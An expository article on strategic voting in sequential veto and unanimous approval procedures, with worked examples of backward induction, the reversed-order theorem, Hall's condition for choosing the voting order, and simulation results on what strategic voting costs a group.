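# Strategic voting in sequential veto procedures and whether outcomes reveal voters' true judgements

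## How sequential veto voting works and what a revealing vote would be

In a sequential veto procedure, the members of a small group vote one after another, and each of them can rule something out alone. One member can therefore stop an option that everyone else supports, whereas under majority rule 51 per cent of the voters can decide everything against the wishes of the other 49 per cent. Groups have reason to use veto procedures where an outcome that one member cannot accept would defeat the purpose of deciding together. *Veto Core Consistent Preference Aggregation* (Kondratev and Ianovski, 2024) gives the example of an environmental treaty that countries join voluntarily, where diplomats who cannot accept the text will leave.

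Everyone can see the votes, but they don't necessarily reveal voters' opinions. A voter who anticipates the others' moves may strike an option without disliking it, or approve a proposal without believing in it.

### Two procedures

In sequential veto voting, voters take turns striking (removing) one option from a list until one remains. Suppose an employer and an employee must choose an arbitrator from a list of three names. The employer ranks them Archer, Bell, Cole, from best to worst, and the employee ranks them Bell, Cole, Archer. The employer goes first. If both remove the name they like least, the employer strikes Cole, the employee strikes Archer, and Bell gets the job. A list of *m* options takes *m* − 1 strikes. The group decides beforehand who makes each strike, and one person may have several turns. Veto rules are used in practice to choose arbitrators. *Computing the Proportional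 Veto Core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2021) reports that nearly every rule two parties use to choose an arbitrator picks a name from the top half of both their rankings.

An approval gate is a procedure in which a proposal passes only if every voter, called a reviewer, approves it. For instance, three partners in a bakery might agree to buy a second oven only if all three say yes. If one refuses, they don't buy it. A jury that can convict only unanimously works the same way. A block at a gate settles the result at once, because the status quo stays. In sequential veto voting, a strike removes one option and leaves the rest to the next voter, so anyone who strikes early has to consider how later voters will act on the shorter list.

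Both procedures are sequential (voters act one at a time) and open (each voter knows the earlier votes before voting). Dekel and Piccione (2000), in *Sequential Voting Procedures in Symmetric Binary Elections*, call a two-option vote of this kind roll-call voting and compare it with a simultaneous ballot, in which nobody knows how anyone else has voted.

People use "independent" in several senses. A veto is independent in that it needs nobody's support. Votes are causally independent if no vote influences another, which a secret ballot ensures but an open sequence does not. Votes are probabilistically independent if learning that one voter is right doesn't change the probability that another is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns against inferring probabilistic independence from causal independence, since voters who never speak to each other may still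 rely on the same evidence. If two of the bakery's partners have read the same sales forecast and it is wrong, both will probably make the same mistake.

### Mueller's voting by veto

Formal study of these procedures began with "Voting by Veto" (1978), in which the economist Dennis Mueller considered how a group should decide on the funding of public goods. As Kondratev and Ianovski describe the scheme, each of *n* people submits a spending proposal, and the status quo is added as one more option. The people then take turns crossing out one option each, which leaves exactly one of the *n* + 1 options.

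Ianovski and Kondratev write that Mueller's explicit aim was to protect the individual from unfair treatment. Each member can veto an option, so nobody has to end up with their least preferred one. Members also have a reason to make their proposals attractive to the others, because the group draws the voting order by lot after the proposals are in. A proposer cannot count on moving first, and a proposal that offers the others nothing is likely to be vetoed. De Almeida, Morais and Nurmi (2019) note in *Sequential Voting by Veto* that, with strict rankings, the procedure never selects an option when another would have been better for everyone.

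Hervé Moulin, another economist, later allowed voters several vetoes each, so the number of options no longer had to be exactly one more than the number of voters. In *Sequential Elimination Voting Games*, the computer scientists Pavloff, Cazenave and Lang (2022) value the procedure because it requires so little of voters, who name one option to remove at each turn and never have to rank the whole list. They take the options as given and study only how voters eliminate them.

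### Sincere, strategic and informative votes

A sincere vote is the vote a person would cast if it alone settled the matter. In a striking procedure, that means removing the worst remaining option; at an approval gate, it means approving or blocking on one's own judgement. A strategic vote is one that a voter chooses for its effect on their payoff, given what they expect the others to do. Sincere and strategic votes often coincide. For example, the person who makes the last strike does best by removing the worse of the two remaining options, because no one votes afterwards.

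A voter is pivotal when their vote changes the outcome. At an approval gate, a reviewer is pivotal only if every other reviewer has approved or will approve, because a single block defeats the proposal. A strategic reviewer can therefore ignore all other cases when deciding how to vote.

What counts as a voter's "true judgement" depends on the kind of disagreement. Under private values, each voter knows what he or she wants, and the others' information would not change it. The employer and the employee have private values, so their judgements are their rankings of the three names. Under common values, all the voters want the same result but hold different evidence about which choice achieves it. If the bakery's partners share the profits equally and care about nothing else, they all want the oven if and only if it will pay for itself. Their judgements are beliefs, which can be right or wrong.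 The usual model gives each voter a signal, which is private evidence that is correct with a stated probability. Actual groups may combine the two cases, and Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2014) analyse a group whose members have private information and may have either common or private objectives. In such a group, a rule that pools the members' information well may do little to protect a member who stands to lose.

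An informative vote follows the voter's signal: approve on good evidence, block on bad. It is easy to confuse this with a sincere vote. Suppose that a partner starts out 95 per cent confident that the oven will pay, and then receives a bad signal of a kind that is correct 80 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule (the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence), her confidence falls to

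0.95 × 0.2 ÷ (0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8) ≈ 0.83.

If a wasted purchase and a missed opportunity are equally bad, she should still want the oven. Her approval is sincere but not informative, because she would also have approved on a good signal, so nobody can tell from her vote which signal she had.

People who share a goal may still have reason to vote insincerely, even though they have nothing to gain by misleading one another. *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Austen-Smith and Banks, 1996) showed this in a model of majority voting where all the voters want the better of two alternatives. Sincere voting by everyone is not an equilibrium in that model, because at least one voter would do better by voting differently. The same kind of reasoning can lead a reviewer at an approval gate to approve against their own evidence.

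### Reasoning back from the last move

Game theorists use the subgame-perfect equilibrium to predict what strategic voters will do in an open sequence. In this set of strategies, nobody gains by departing from their strategy at any point in the game, including points the voters never reach. To find it, game theorists start with the last voter and work out what that person would do in every possible situation. They then move back a step at a time, with each earlier voter taking the later responses into account.

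De Almeida and colleagues give rankings for the smallest version of Mueller's scheme, which has two voters and needs only two strikes. Suppose Ann has proposed spending a shared fund on a garden, Ben has proposed a playground, and the status quo is to spend nothing. Ann's order is garden, playground, nothing, and Ben's is playground, garden, nothing. Ann strikes first.

Ben's replies come first in the analysis:

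- If Ann strikes "nothing", Ben chooses between the two projects. He strikes the garden, and the playground wins.
- If Ann strikes the playground, Ben chooses between the garden and nothing. He strikes "nothing", and the garden wins.
- If Ann strikes her own garden, Ben keeps the playground.

Ann's best move is to strike the playground, her second choice. This leaves Ben with two options, of which he prefers her project. A sincere strike would have removed "nothing", the option she likes least, and handed Ben his first choice. Novikova and Pospelova (2017) make the same point more generally in *A lemma in open sequential voting by veto*: vetoing one's least preferred remaining option is intuitive but may not be equilibrium play.

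The method assumes that the voters know each other's rankings and that each trusts the others to reason equally well. *Paradoxes in Sequential Voting* (2018) explains that, under these assumptions, sequential voting always has a subgame-perfect equilibrium, and if no voter is indifferent between two options, every such equilibrium leads to the same outcome. Different series of votes may still lead to that outcome, which matters to anyone who wants to learn the voters' opinions from the votes.

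When reviewers hold private signals, the analyst must also specify what each reviewer believes about the others' evidence after seeing their votes. Dekel and Piccione therefore use sequential equilibrium, a related concept that includes these beliefs.

### Four questions in one

"Does the procedure reveal the voters' true judgements?" runs together four questions:

1. Is each vote sincere?
2. Can an observer infer each voter's judgement from the record of votes?
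3. Is the outcome the one that sincere votes would have given?
4. Is the outcome the one that the voters' pooled evidence would favour?

A yes to one of them does not guarantee a yes to any other.

Ann's strike against the playground was insincere, and it changed the result, since the playground would have won under sincere play. If she had instead ranked the playground below spending nothing, she would have struck it sincerely, and Ben, with the same ranking as before, would again have struck "nothing". The two records are identical, so an observer cannot tell from them whether Ann considers the playground a good second best or the worst option. An observer who knows Ben's ranking and trusts Ann to vote strategically can still infer from her strike, even if it was insincere, that she prefers the garden to the playground, because otherwise she would have struck something else.

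In the arbitrator example, an insincere vote can leave the outcome unchanged. Archer is the employer's favourite, but she knows the employee will strike Archer at the first opportunity. If she strikes Archer herself, the employee strikes Cole and Bell gets the job, as under sincere voting. Most people in her position would probably strike Cole, but she neither gains nor loses by striking Archer, so either strike is consistent with equilibrium play. An observer who took her strike against Archer at face value would conclude that she likes her favourite candidate least. In a four-option example from Pavloff and colleagues, one voter can likewise strike either the worst or the best of the three options that remain at her turn without changing the winner.

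Ianovski and Kondratev, summarising research from around 1980, write that truthful votes may not form an equilibrium, but that equally sophisticated voters can be expected to elect the same alternative as truthful voters would. The example of Ann and Ben contradicts this if the claim is read as covering every fixed order of voting. Pavloff and colleagues proved that, in general, strategic voters reach the outcome that sincere voters would reach if the order of turns were reversed.

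When voters have common values, there is a fact their evidence bears on, so we can ask whether the outcome fits the pooled evidence. Dekel and Piccione give the usual test, that a vote has aggregated the voters' information if the outcome would stay the same once everyone knew everything that anyone knows. An approval gate can fail this test even when every vote is sincere. Suppose the bakery's partners start with even odds that the oven will pay, and each gets a signal that is correct 80 per cent of the time, with independent errors. Two signals are good and one is bad. The chance of that particular combination is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 if the oven will pay and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 if it will not, so the signals together make the odds four to one that it will. But the partner with the bad signal, going by that alone, puts the odds at four to one against, so he blocks the purchase.

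If the other two have also voted by their signals, every vote is both sincere and informative, and an observer can tell all three partners' judgements from the votes. The outcome is still the wrong decision given the partners' combined evidence, at least if the two kinds of mistake are equally serious. This assumes that the signals are separate pieces of evidence. If the two optimistic partners both based their view on the same sales forecast, there is only one good signal and one bad one, so the odds are even and the evidence no longer favours the purchase.

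## Striking out options in turn when preferences are known

Ann and Ben knew each other's rankings, and neither was indifferent between any two options. When this is true of all voters, we can quickly find the option strategic voters will end up with by reversing the order of turns and having each voter strike their least favourite option still on the list. Ann had the first turn and Ben the second, so in the reversed order Ben strikes "nothing", Ann then strikes the playground, and the garden wins. Reasoning back from the last move gave the same result.

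### The reversed-order theorem

Pavloff and colleagues prove that the shortcut works for any number of voters and any order of turns, including orders in which some people strike more often than others. They assume that every ranking is strict (without ties) and that everyone knows all the rankings. Every subgame-perfect equilibrium then elects the option that sincere voters would elect if they took their turns in the opposite order. With ten options, voters can play the game in 10! = 3,628,800 ways, but the reversed order gives the winner in nine strikes.

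The idea is older than the paper by Pavloff and colleagues. *Sequential Voting by Veto* credits Mueller with finding that his procedure has a single outcome when rankings are strict. Moulin (1979) predicted the outcome by a different method in *Dominance Solvable Voting Schemes*. A strategy is dominated if some other strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. Moulin showed that in voting by veto one can delete the dominated strategies, then those that become dominated as a result, and continue until the outcome is settled. In 1992 the voting theorists Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover extended Mueller's and Moulin's method to groups that select several options at once. They worked out the strikes in reverse order, from the last voter to the first. Pavloff and colleagues cite none of this work and present their theorem as a generalisation of a 2006 result by the economist Nejat Anbarci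 about two people who take turns striking out options.

The proof is by induction on the length of the list. With two options there is only one strike, so the order of turns is the same forwards and backwards. Now suppose the theorem holds for every shorter list.

Pavloff and colleagues look at the last voter. If her least preferred option is one of the final two, she will strike it, so it can't win. The others therefore have no reason to strike it themselves and can act as if it were already gone. This leaves a game with one fewer option and one fewer turn, for which the theorem holds by assumption. The result is the same as if the last voter had moved first and struck her worst option.

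If another voter struck the last voter's worst option, the last voter could remove a different one, and we have not yet shown that nobody could profit from that. We can show it by considering the first voter's choice. After the first voter's strike, the other voters play on a shorter list, so by assumption the result is the one they would reach by striking sincerely in reverse order. If they did this on the full list, before the first voter had removed anything, they would leave two options, *x* and *y*.

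- If the first voter strikes *y*, the others remove exactly what they removed before, and *x* wins.
- If she strikes *x*, then *y* wins for the same reason.
- If she strikes an option that one of the others would have removed, that person removes their next-worst option instead. This may deprive somebody else of a target, who then also moves on to the next-worst option, and so on. By the end, everything that the others would have removed is gone, along with either *x* or *y*.

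The first voter can therefore get only *x* or *y*. She chooses the one she prefers, which is also the one she would keep if she struck last and did so sincerely. This proves the theorem for the longer list.

Each strike leaves a smaller game of the same kind, so the same reasoning applies at every turn. However many options are left, a voter who expects everyone to play strategically is choosing between exactly two outcomes.

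### A three-voter example

Pavloff and colleagues give an example with four options and three voters, who have one strike each and take their turns in the order 1, 2, 3. From best to worst, their rankings are:

- Voter 1: *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*
- Voter 2: *c*, *b*, *a*, *d*
- Voter 3: *c*, *a*, *d*, *b*

If everyone votes sincerely, voter 1 strikes *d*, voter 2 strikes *a*, and voter 3 strikes *b*, so *c* wins. In the reversed order, voter 3 strikes *b*, voter 2 strikes *d*, and voter 1 strikes *c*, so *a* wins. By the theorem, *a* is the equilibrium outcome.

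Working through the game directly confirms it. The table gives the best replies to each strike that voter 1 could make.

| Voter 1 strikes | Voters 2 and 3 then remove, in either order | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | *b* and *d* | *c* |
| *b* | *a* and *d* | *c* |
| *c* | *b* and *d* | *a* |
| *d* | *a* and *b* | *c* |

Voter 1 gets her favourite only by striking *c*, her third choice. Voters 2 and 3 both like *c* best, so neither will remove it. She likes *d* even less, but she can leave it to voter 2, who also ranks it last and will not let it win. If she sincerely struck *d* herself, the other two would be free to remove *a* and *b*, leaving *c* as the winner.

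Once *c* has been struck, voter 2 must strike *a*, *b* or *d*. If he strikes *a*, voter 3 strikes *b*, and *d*, voter 2's worst option, wins. If he strikes either *b* or *d*, voter 3 strikes the other and *a* wins. Voter 2 would like *b* to win, but voter 3 ranks it last and would strike it next, so voter 2 loses nothing by striking it himself.

### What the strikes reveal

Suppose that an observer sees voter 2 strike *b*, knows voter 3's ranking, and assumes that both vote strategically. The observer can conclude only that voter 2 prefers *a* to *d*, since those were the two outcomes he could bring about. Of the 24 possible rankings of four options, 12 put *a* above *d*. If voter 2 had struck *d* instead, the observer could have concluded the same thing and nothing more.

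Voter 1's strike against *c* is ambiguous in the same way as Ann's against the playground. An observer who knows the other two rankings can infer from it that she prefers *a* to *c*, but she would also have struck *c* if her ranking had been *a*, *b*, *d*, *c*.

Sincere strikes reveal more about voters' preferences than strategic ones. A sincere voter who strikes one of four options shows that she prefers each of the other three to it. The next sincere strike reveals two comparisons and the last reveals one, for a total of six. Three strategic strikes reveal only one comparison each, and an observer must also know the later voters' rankings to work out which one. Those rankings may be what the observer wanted to learn from the record.

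An observer who sees only the winner learns even less. Each voter in the example could have removed one option, so if *a* wins, the observer can conclude that nobody ranks it last. This rules out only 6 of the 24 possible rankings for each voter.

### Sincere, optimal and canonical voting

Felsenthal and Machover distinguished three ways of voting by veto: sincere, optimal and canonical. An optimal strike secures the best result the voter can still get. A voter may have several optimal strikes, as voter 2 does, and canonical voting selects one of them for each voter.

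The canonical strikes are assigned in reverse order, from the last voter to the first. Each voter is assigned their least preferred option among those that remain. In the example, voter 3 is assigned *b*, voter 2 *d* and voter 1 *c*. The voters then strike in the actual order, so the record is *c*, *d*, *b*. Sincere voters would have struck *d*, *a*, *b*, and optimal voters could have struck either *c*, *d*, *b* or *c*, *b*, *d*.

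The proof of the theorem shows why canonical voting is optimal. The first voter can choose between the two options left when the others strike sincerely in reverse order, and her canonical strike removes the one she likes less. Her strike doesn't change the later voters' assignments, so each of them faces the same kind of choice. To find a canonical strike, a voter needs to know the rankings of those who vote later, but not of those who have already voted.

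Canonical voting also bears on whether voters can see their own strategic strikes as reasonable. It may be hard to persuade a committee member to strike an option she likes when one she likes less is still on the list. Novikova and Pospelova therefore asked when an equilibrium strike is "intuitively rational". They proved that if rankings are strict, there is always an equilibrium series of strikes in which each voter removes an option they like less than the eventual winner.

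When voters make their canonical strikes, each prefers the winner to the option he strikes, because that option is the worst of a set that still includes the winner. In the record *c*, *d*, *b*, voter 1 prefers *a* to *c*, voter 2 prefers *a* to *d*, and voter 3 prefers *a* to *b*. The record *c*, *b*, *d* is also consistent with equilibrium, but it lacks this property, because voter 2 strikes *b* and then gets *a*, which he likes less.

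A voter can therefore ignore every option she prefers to the expected winner. She still needs to know what the winner will be, which, as Novikova and Pospelova acknowledge, requires complete information about the others' preferences. Their result also doesn't guarantee that voters will choose the reasonable strike when another is just as good for them.

If an observer knew that everyone voted canonically, the record would be as informative as a sincere one. The observer would just have to read it backwards, as though voter 3 had struck *b* from the full list, voter 2 had struck *d* from *a*, *c* and *d*, and voter 1 had chosen between *a* and *c*. All six comparisons that follow from this reading are correct. An observer who assumed the votes were sincere would wrongly conclude that voter 1 likes *c* least. The backward reading would also fail if voter 2 had struck *b* instead, because the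 observer would conclude that voter 3 likes *d* least, when it is actually *b*.

An observer can thus learn a good deal from the strikes, but only by knowing how the voters chose them, which can't be taken for granted. In *Sophisticated Voting under the Sequential Voting by Veto*, Yuval (2002) found that canonical voting predicted behaviour better than sincere voting in laboratory groups of three, while the reverse held in groups of five.

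### When strategy leaves the result unchanged

Some orders, such as 1, 2, 2, 1, are palindromes. Reversing them changes nothing, so strategic voters elect the same option as sincere voters would. Pavloff and colleagues point out that an individual might still gain by voting insincerely, but the voters' manipulations have no effect on the result when everyone responds to everyone else as well as possible.

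For example, suppose two voters strike options in the order 1, 2, 1. Voter 1 ranks the options *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, and voter 2 ranks them *c*, *b*, *a*, *d*. Under sincere voting, voter 1 strikes *d*, voter 2 strikes *a*, and voter 1 strikes *c*, which leaves *b*. If voter 2 were sure to vote sincerely, voter 1 could do better by striking *c* first. Voter 2 would then strike *d*, and voter 1 would strike *b* and get *a*. But if voter 2 is strategic, they respond to the loss of *c* by striking *a*. Voter 1 then strikes *d*, so *b* still wins.

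Mueller's scheme draws the order by lot, which makes every order as likely as its reverse. Each option therefore has the same chance of winning whether voters vote strategically or sincerely. Once the order is drawn, though, strategic voting may still change the result.

The order also ceases to matter if the voters dislike different things. Take each voter with *q* strikes and list his or her *q* worst options. If no option appears on two of these lists, together they contain every option but one, and that option wins whether people are sincere or strategic. Three voters with the following rankings, given in *Sequential Voting by Veto*, have one strike each:

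- Voter 1: *a*, *b*, *d*, *c*
- Voter 2: *b*, *c*, *d*, *a*
- Voter 3: *c*, *a*, *d*, *b*

Each voter strikes their worst option, and *d* wins. These votes are both sincere and optimal, and an observer who takes them at face value learns what each voter likes least. But *d* is everyone's third choice, and it would lose a head-to-head vote against any other option by two votes to one. Voting theorists call such an option a Condorcet loser. It wins here because the procedure gives more weight to what each person wants to avoid than to what most people prefer.

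The same chapter has a less awkward case with five voters and six options. Four voters rank *a* first and *b* second, while the fifth ranks *b* first and *a* last. Whatever order they vote in, the fifth voter removes *a* and the other four remove everything else except *b*. The option that four of the five voters rank first loses, but the winner is everyone's first or second choice.

### Options that a voter can always avoid

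In all of these examples, nobody ends up with their worst option. More generally, a voter with *q* strikes never gets one of their *q* worst options in equilibrium. Under sincere voting, such a voter strikes their worst remaining option at each turn, so all *q* of those options are gone by the end. Strategic voting gives the same result as sincere voting in the reverse order, and reversing the order doesn't change how many strikes each voter has, so the guarantee still holds.

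Voters can also have this protection when they all veto at the same time. In *Voting by Simultaneous Vetoes*, Kirneva and Núñez (2021) study a procedure for three or more people who together have one veto fewer than there are options. If several options survive, a lottery picks the winner. In equilibrium, no two people veto the same option, so only one option survives. A voter with *v* vetoes again avoids his or her *v* worst options.

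Kirneva and Núñez also show that the options that can win are those that sincere voters would reach by striking one at a time in some order. In the three-voter example with equilibrium outcome *a*, the six orders lead only to *a* or *c*, so one of those two would win a simultaneous vote as well. Taking turns in the open determines which of the two wins, but doesn't make it possible for *b* or *d* to win.

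### Groups with both sincere and strategic voters

Real groups probably include some people who think ahead and some who simply strike what they like least. Pavloff and colleagues extend their theorem to such groups, assuming the strategic voters know who is sincere. The outcome is what is left after the sincere voters make all their strikes in their actual order and the strategic voters then strike sincerely, in reverse order, from the remaining options.

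A strategic voter gains nothing by striking an option that a sincere voter would otherwise strike later, because the sincere voter would then strike their next-worst option instead. The order in which strategic and sincere voters alternate therefore does not affect the outcome, as long as the order within each group stays the same.

Suppose that only voter 1 is strategic in the example where sincere voting elects *c*. Voter 2 strikes *d* and voter 3 strikes *b*, which leaves voter 1 to choose *a* over *c*. If only voter 1 is sincere, she strikes *d*, then voter 3 strikes *b* and voter 2 chooses *c* over *a*. In every combination of strategic and sincere voters, *a* wins if voter 1 is strategic and *c* wins if she is sincere. An observer who knew all three rankings could therefore tell from the winner whether voter 1 had voted strategically, but not whether the other two had.

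Strategic voting by one person can also help somebody else. In a second example by Pavloff and colleagues, four voters have the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 4 and the following rankings:

- Voter 1: *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *e*, *f*
- Voter 2: *e*, *d*, *c*, *b*, *a*, *f*
- Voter 3: *f*, *d*, *e*, *b*, *c*, *a*
- Voter 4: *a*, *f*, *e*, *c*, *d*, *b*

If everyone is sincere, *e* wins. If voters 1 and 3 are strategic, the sincere voters remove *f*, *b* and *d*, voter 3 removes *a*, and voter 1 chooses *c* over *e*. This gives voter 1 her third choice instead of her fifth. Voter 3 also voted strategically but gained nothing from the change, because she prefers *e* to *c*.

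### What strategy costs the group

Pavloff and colleagues use the Borda score to judge whether such changes are good or bad for the group as a whole. An option gets one point from each voter for every option that voter ranks below it. In the three-voter example, the sincere winner *c* has 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 points, and the equilibrium winner *a* has 3 + 1 + 2 = 6. The sincerity ratio, which is the sincere winner's score divided by the equilibrium winner's, is 7/6. If the order of turns is 3, 2, 1, *a* is the sincere winner and *c* is the equilibrium winner, so the ratio is 6/7 and strategic voting raises the group's score.

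A second measure is the price of anarchy. It compares the equilibrium winner with the option that has the highest score of all, whether or not sincere voters would elect that option, and it takes the worst case over all possible rankings. With *n* voters, *m* options and at most *q* strikes for any one person, the price of anarchy is

(*q* − 1 + (*n* − 1)(*m* − 1)) ÷ (*m* − 1).

For three voters with one strike each and four options, this comes to 2.

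The formula follows from the guarantee that strikes provide. Each voter ranks at least as many options below the winner as they have strikes, so the winner has at least *m* − 1 points in total. A rival gets (*n* − 1)(*m* − 1) points if all but one of the voters rank it first. The remaining voter must prefer the winner, and the gap is widest if this voter has the most strikes and ranks the rival just below the winner, which gives the rival another *q* − 1 points. But the rival is then among this voter's *q* worst options and couldn't have won under sincere voting either, so the loss in this worst case comes from the vetoes themselves rather than from strategic voting.

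The sincerity ratio is therefore a better guide to what strategy costs. Pavloff and colleagues show that it can't exceed

(*q* + (*n* − 1)(*m* − 1)) ÷ *m*.

They construct a case with three voters and seven options that reaches this limit. The voters strike in the order 1, 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, so voter 1 has four of the six strikes. Voters 2 and 3 rank the sincere winner, *s*, first and the equilibrium winner, *t*, second from last, while voter 1 slightly prefers *t* to *s*. Voter 1 also dislikes voter 3's worst option, *u*.

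Under sincere voting, voter 1 strikes *u* early, which leaves voter 3 free to strike *t*, and *s* wins with 16 points. A strategic voter 1 leaves *u* for voter 3 to strike and strikes *s* instead, so *t* wins with only 7 points. The three-voter example works the same way, with voter 1 leaving *d* to voter 2. Strategic voters gain by leaving an option that others also dislike for someone else to strike, so they can't change the result when no two voters' lists of worst options overlap.

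Such cases are rare in the paper's simulations. Pavloff and colleagues went through every combination of rankings for two voters with eight options and three voters with seven. One voter's ranking can stay fixed, since changing it only renames the options, which leaves 40,320 combinations for two voters and about 25.4 million for three. The table gives the sincerity ratio for some of the orders they tested.

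| Voters and options | Order | Average ratio | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 8 | 1222111 | 0.99 | 1.25 |
| 3 and 7 | 123123 | 1.01 | 2.00 |
| 3 and 7 | 123321 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 and 7 | 112233 | 1.01 | 2.00 |
| 3 and 7 | 111223 | 1.05 | 2.14 |

Five voters and ten options give too many combinations to check, so the researchers drew about 3.6 million at random for each of four orders. When the rankings were unrelated, the average sincerity ratio was between 1.01 and 1.09, although the theoretical limits were 3.8 and 3.9. The highest Borda score was on average 5 to 10 per cent above the equilibrium winner's, whereas in the worst case for one of the orders it would have been more than four times as high. The researchers also used the Mallows model, which generates similar rankings by scattering them around a common one. When the rankings were very similar, sincere and strategic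 voters both elected the option with the highest Borda score.

Strategy can change the winner often and still leave the average close to 1, because gains and losses can cancel out. For the order 123123 they cancel exactly. Its reverse, 321321, is the same pattern with voters 1 and 3 exchanged, so every combination of rankings in which strategy lowers the group's score is matched by another in which strategy raises it by the same factor. The average is slightly above 1 only because of how ratios average. For example, ratios of 2 and ½ average 1.25. The same is true of 112233. For these two orders, then, the simulations give no evidence that strategic voting makes the group worse off overall, but they do not show how often it changes the decision.

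The Borda score is also a debatable standard for a veto procedure, because it lets modest gains for several people outweigh one person's severe loss. Mueller wanted individuals to be able to refuse that kind of trade-off.

Finally, the calculations assume complete knowledge and perfect rationality, and Pavloff and colleagues concede that neither is realistic. A voter who misjudges the others' preferences can do badly. In the three-voter example, voter 1 strikes *c* because she trusts voter 2 to keep *d* from winning. If voters 2 and 3 both turn out to prefer *d* to *a* and *b*, then *d*, her worst option, will win, though she could have ruled it out with a sincere strike.

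## The order of strikes, unknown preferences and observed behaviour

Strategic voters who know one another's rankings reach a single result for a given order of turns, but a different order may change that result. Whoever sets the order can therefore influence the decision without striking any option.

### Choosing the order

In *Дополнительный игрок в задаче о вето-голосовании* ("An Additional Player in the Veto-Voting Problem"), Mashechkin and Novikova consider a board of directors choosing a plan to reform a company. Each director proposes one plan, "no reform" is also an option, and everyone has one strike. The chair votes first and wants to know when she can get her own plan adopted, if necessary by choosing the order in which the others vote.

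Their smallest example has three directors. With names added and the chair's lower preferences filled in, the rankings from best to worst are:

- Chair: A, B, C, no reform
- Dev: B, C, A, no reform
- Erin: C, A, B, no reform

Suppose Dev votes second and Erin last. The chair then can't get her own plan, whichever of the other options she strikes. If she strikes B, C wins, because Dev and Erin both like it best of what remains. If she strikes C, Dev can rely on Erin to remove "no reform", so he strikes A, and B wins. If she strikes "no reform", Dev strikes A, Erin strikes B, and C wins.

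The chair can get A if Erin votes second and Dev last. The chair strikes C, which leaves A, B and "no reform". Of these, Erin prefers A. If she struck "no reform", Dev would strike A, so she strikes B instead. Dev then has to strike "no reform", and A wins.

Voting last is a disadvantage in this example, because the others can leave "no reform" for the last voter to strike. A wins if Dev votes last, B wins if Erin does, and C wins if the chair does. In each case the last voter gets their third choice.

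### Hall's condition

A can win in some order only if each director can be assigned a different option that he or she likes less than A. Here Dev can be assigned "no reform", Erin B and the chair C. If Erin's ranking were C, B, A, no reform, then "no reform" would be the only option that either she or Dev likes less than A. They couldn't both strike it, so one of them would strike A in any order.

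Philip Hall solved this kind of problem in 1935. The encyclopedia entry *Hall's marriage theorem* explains that we can choose a different element from each of several sets if and only if every group of those sets contains at least as many different elements in total as there are sets in the group. In a striking procedure, each voter's set consists of the options they like less than A. So for every group of voters, the number of options that at least one member likes less than A must be at least the number of voters in the group.

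Mashechkin and Novikova prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient with four voters. In *Вето-голосование в смешанном коллективе из близоруких и рациональных участников* ("Veto Voting in a Mixed Group of Short-Sighted and Rational Participants"), Gudkov (2020) gives the condition for any number of voters when each has one strike and there is one more option than there are voters.

The reversed-order theorem helps explain why the condition works. Under the theorem, the option that wins in equilibrium is the one that survives when everyone strikes sincerely in the reverse order. A sincere voter who spares A must strike an option they like less, and no two voters can strike the same option. A can therefore win only if each voter can be matched with a different option they like less than A.

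Conversely, if the condition holds, we can give each voter a different option that they like less than A. Voters then trade whenever everyone in the trade would receive an option they like even less, until no such trade is possible. At that point, at least one voter must hold the option they like least of all. Otherwise, each voter's least-liked option would be held by someone else, and going from each voter to the holder of that option would eventually lead to a circle of voters who could trade. A voter who holds their least-liked option strikes first, and we repeat the argument for the remaining voters and options. This gives an order in which sincere voters leave A on the list. Strategic voters will leave it there if they take their turns in the opposite order.

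Choosing the order may give the chair little advantage in a small group. If each of the three directors ranks their own plan first, there are 36 possible combinations of Dev's and Erin's rankings. Mashechkin and Novikova find that the chair's plan wins in 14 of them when the order is fixed. They report that she can win in 16 if she chooses the order, but their own condition holds in only 15. The single extra case is the one worked through above.

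The chair may gain more by bringing in a fourth director, who votes last and proposes a plan of their own. If Dev and Erin both like the new plan less than A, the chair's plan wins in 62.5 per cent of the possible combinations, even if she can't change the order, because they have another plan they would rather strike. If both prefer the new plan to A, her plan wins in less than 8 per cent. If she knows nothing about how the others will rank the new plan, her chances are about 30 per cent, which is worse than without the fourth director.

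All of this assumes that the other directors vote strategically, so the chair needs to know how they vote as well as what they want. If Erin strikes what she likes least, she will remove "no reform", which frees Dev to strike A, and the chair's plan will lose whatever the order of strikes. Gudkov gives a similar example and shows that an option can win in a group of sincere and strategic voters only if the sincere voters can strike in some order that leaves a list on which the option meets Hall's condition for the strategic voters.

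### Voting without knowing the others' preferences

A voter who doesn't know the others' rankings can't predict how they will respond. A cautious voter can compare the worst result each strike could lead to and choose the strike whose worst result is least bad. Game theorists call this maximin play. *Worst Case in Voting and Bargaining* (Bogomolnaia, Holzman and Moulin, 2021) uses the term "guarantee" for the worst-case welfare a person can secure when everyone else is against them.

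When each voter has one strike, a cautious strike is also a sincere one. After a voter strikes an option, the later voters have just enough strikes to remove all but one of the remaining options, and any of those could survive. So the only way a voter can be sure of avoiding their least preferred remaining option is to strike it.

A voter with several strikes has more freedom. Suppose she has the first and last of three strikes on a list of four options. She can strike her second-worst option first and save her other strike for the worst. Whatever the other voter does, she will get one of her top two. She has voted cautiously but not sincerely, and she didn't need to know the other voter's preferences or strategy. An observer who assumed she struck her least favourite option first would be wrong.

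*Prudence versus sophistication in voting strategy* (Moulin, 1981) compares prudent voters, who play maximin, with sophisticated voters, who anticipate one another's moves. Ianovski and Kondratev credit Moulin with showing that the sincere outcome of voting by veto corresponds to maximin behaviour. Together with the reversed-order theorem, this means that if voters with one strike each switch from prudence to sophistication, the outcome is the same as if they had stayed prudent and struck in the reverse order.

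With prudent colleagues, the chair would therefore need to do the opposite. Suppose everyone on the board is prudent. If the order is chair, Erin, Dev, then the chair strikes "no reform", Erin strikes B, Dev strikes A, and C wins. If the order is Dev, Erin, chair, then Dev strikes "no reform", Erin strikes B, the chair strikes C, and the chair's own plan wins.

A voter needs little knowledge of the others' preferences to play maximin, but ignores whatever they do know by playing it. An employer may be unsure how a union ranks most of the arbitrators on a list, yet be certain that the union will never accept a particular one. Striking that person would be overly cautious. Most voters probably know something about the others' preferences, but less than the complete knowledge that backward reasoning requires.

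### What the order cannot change

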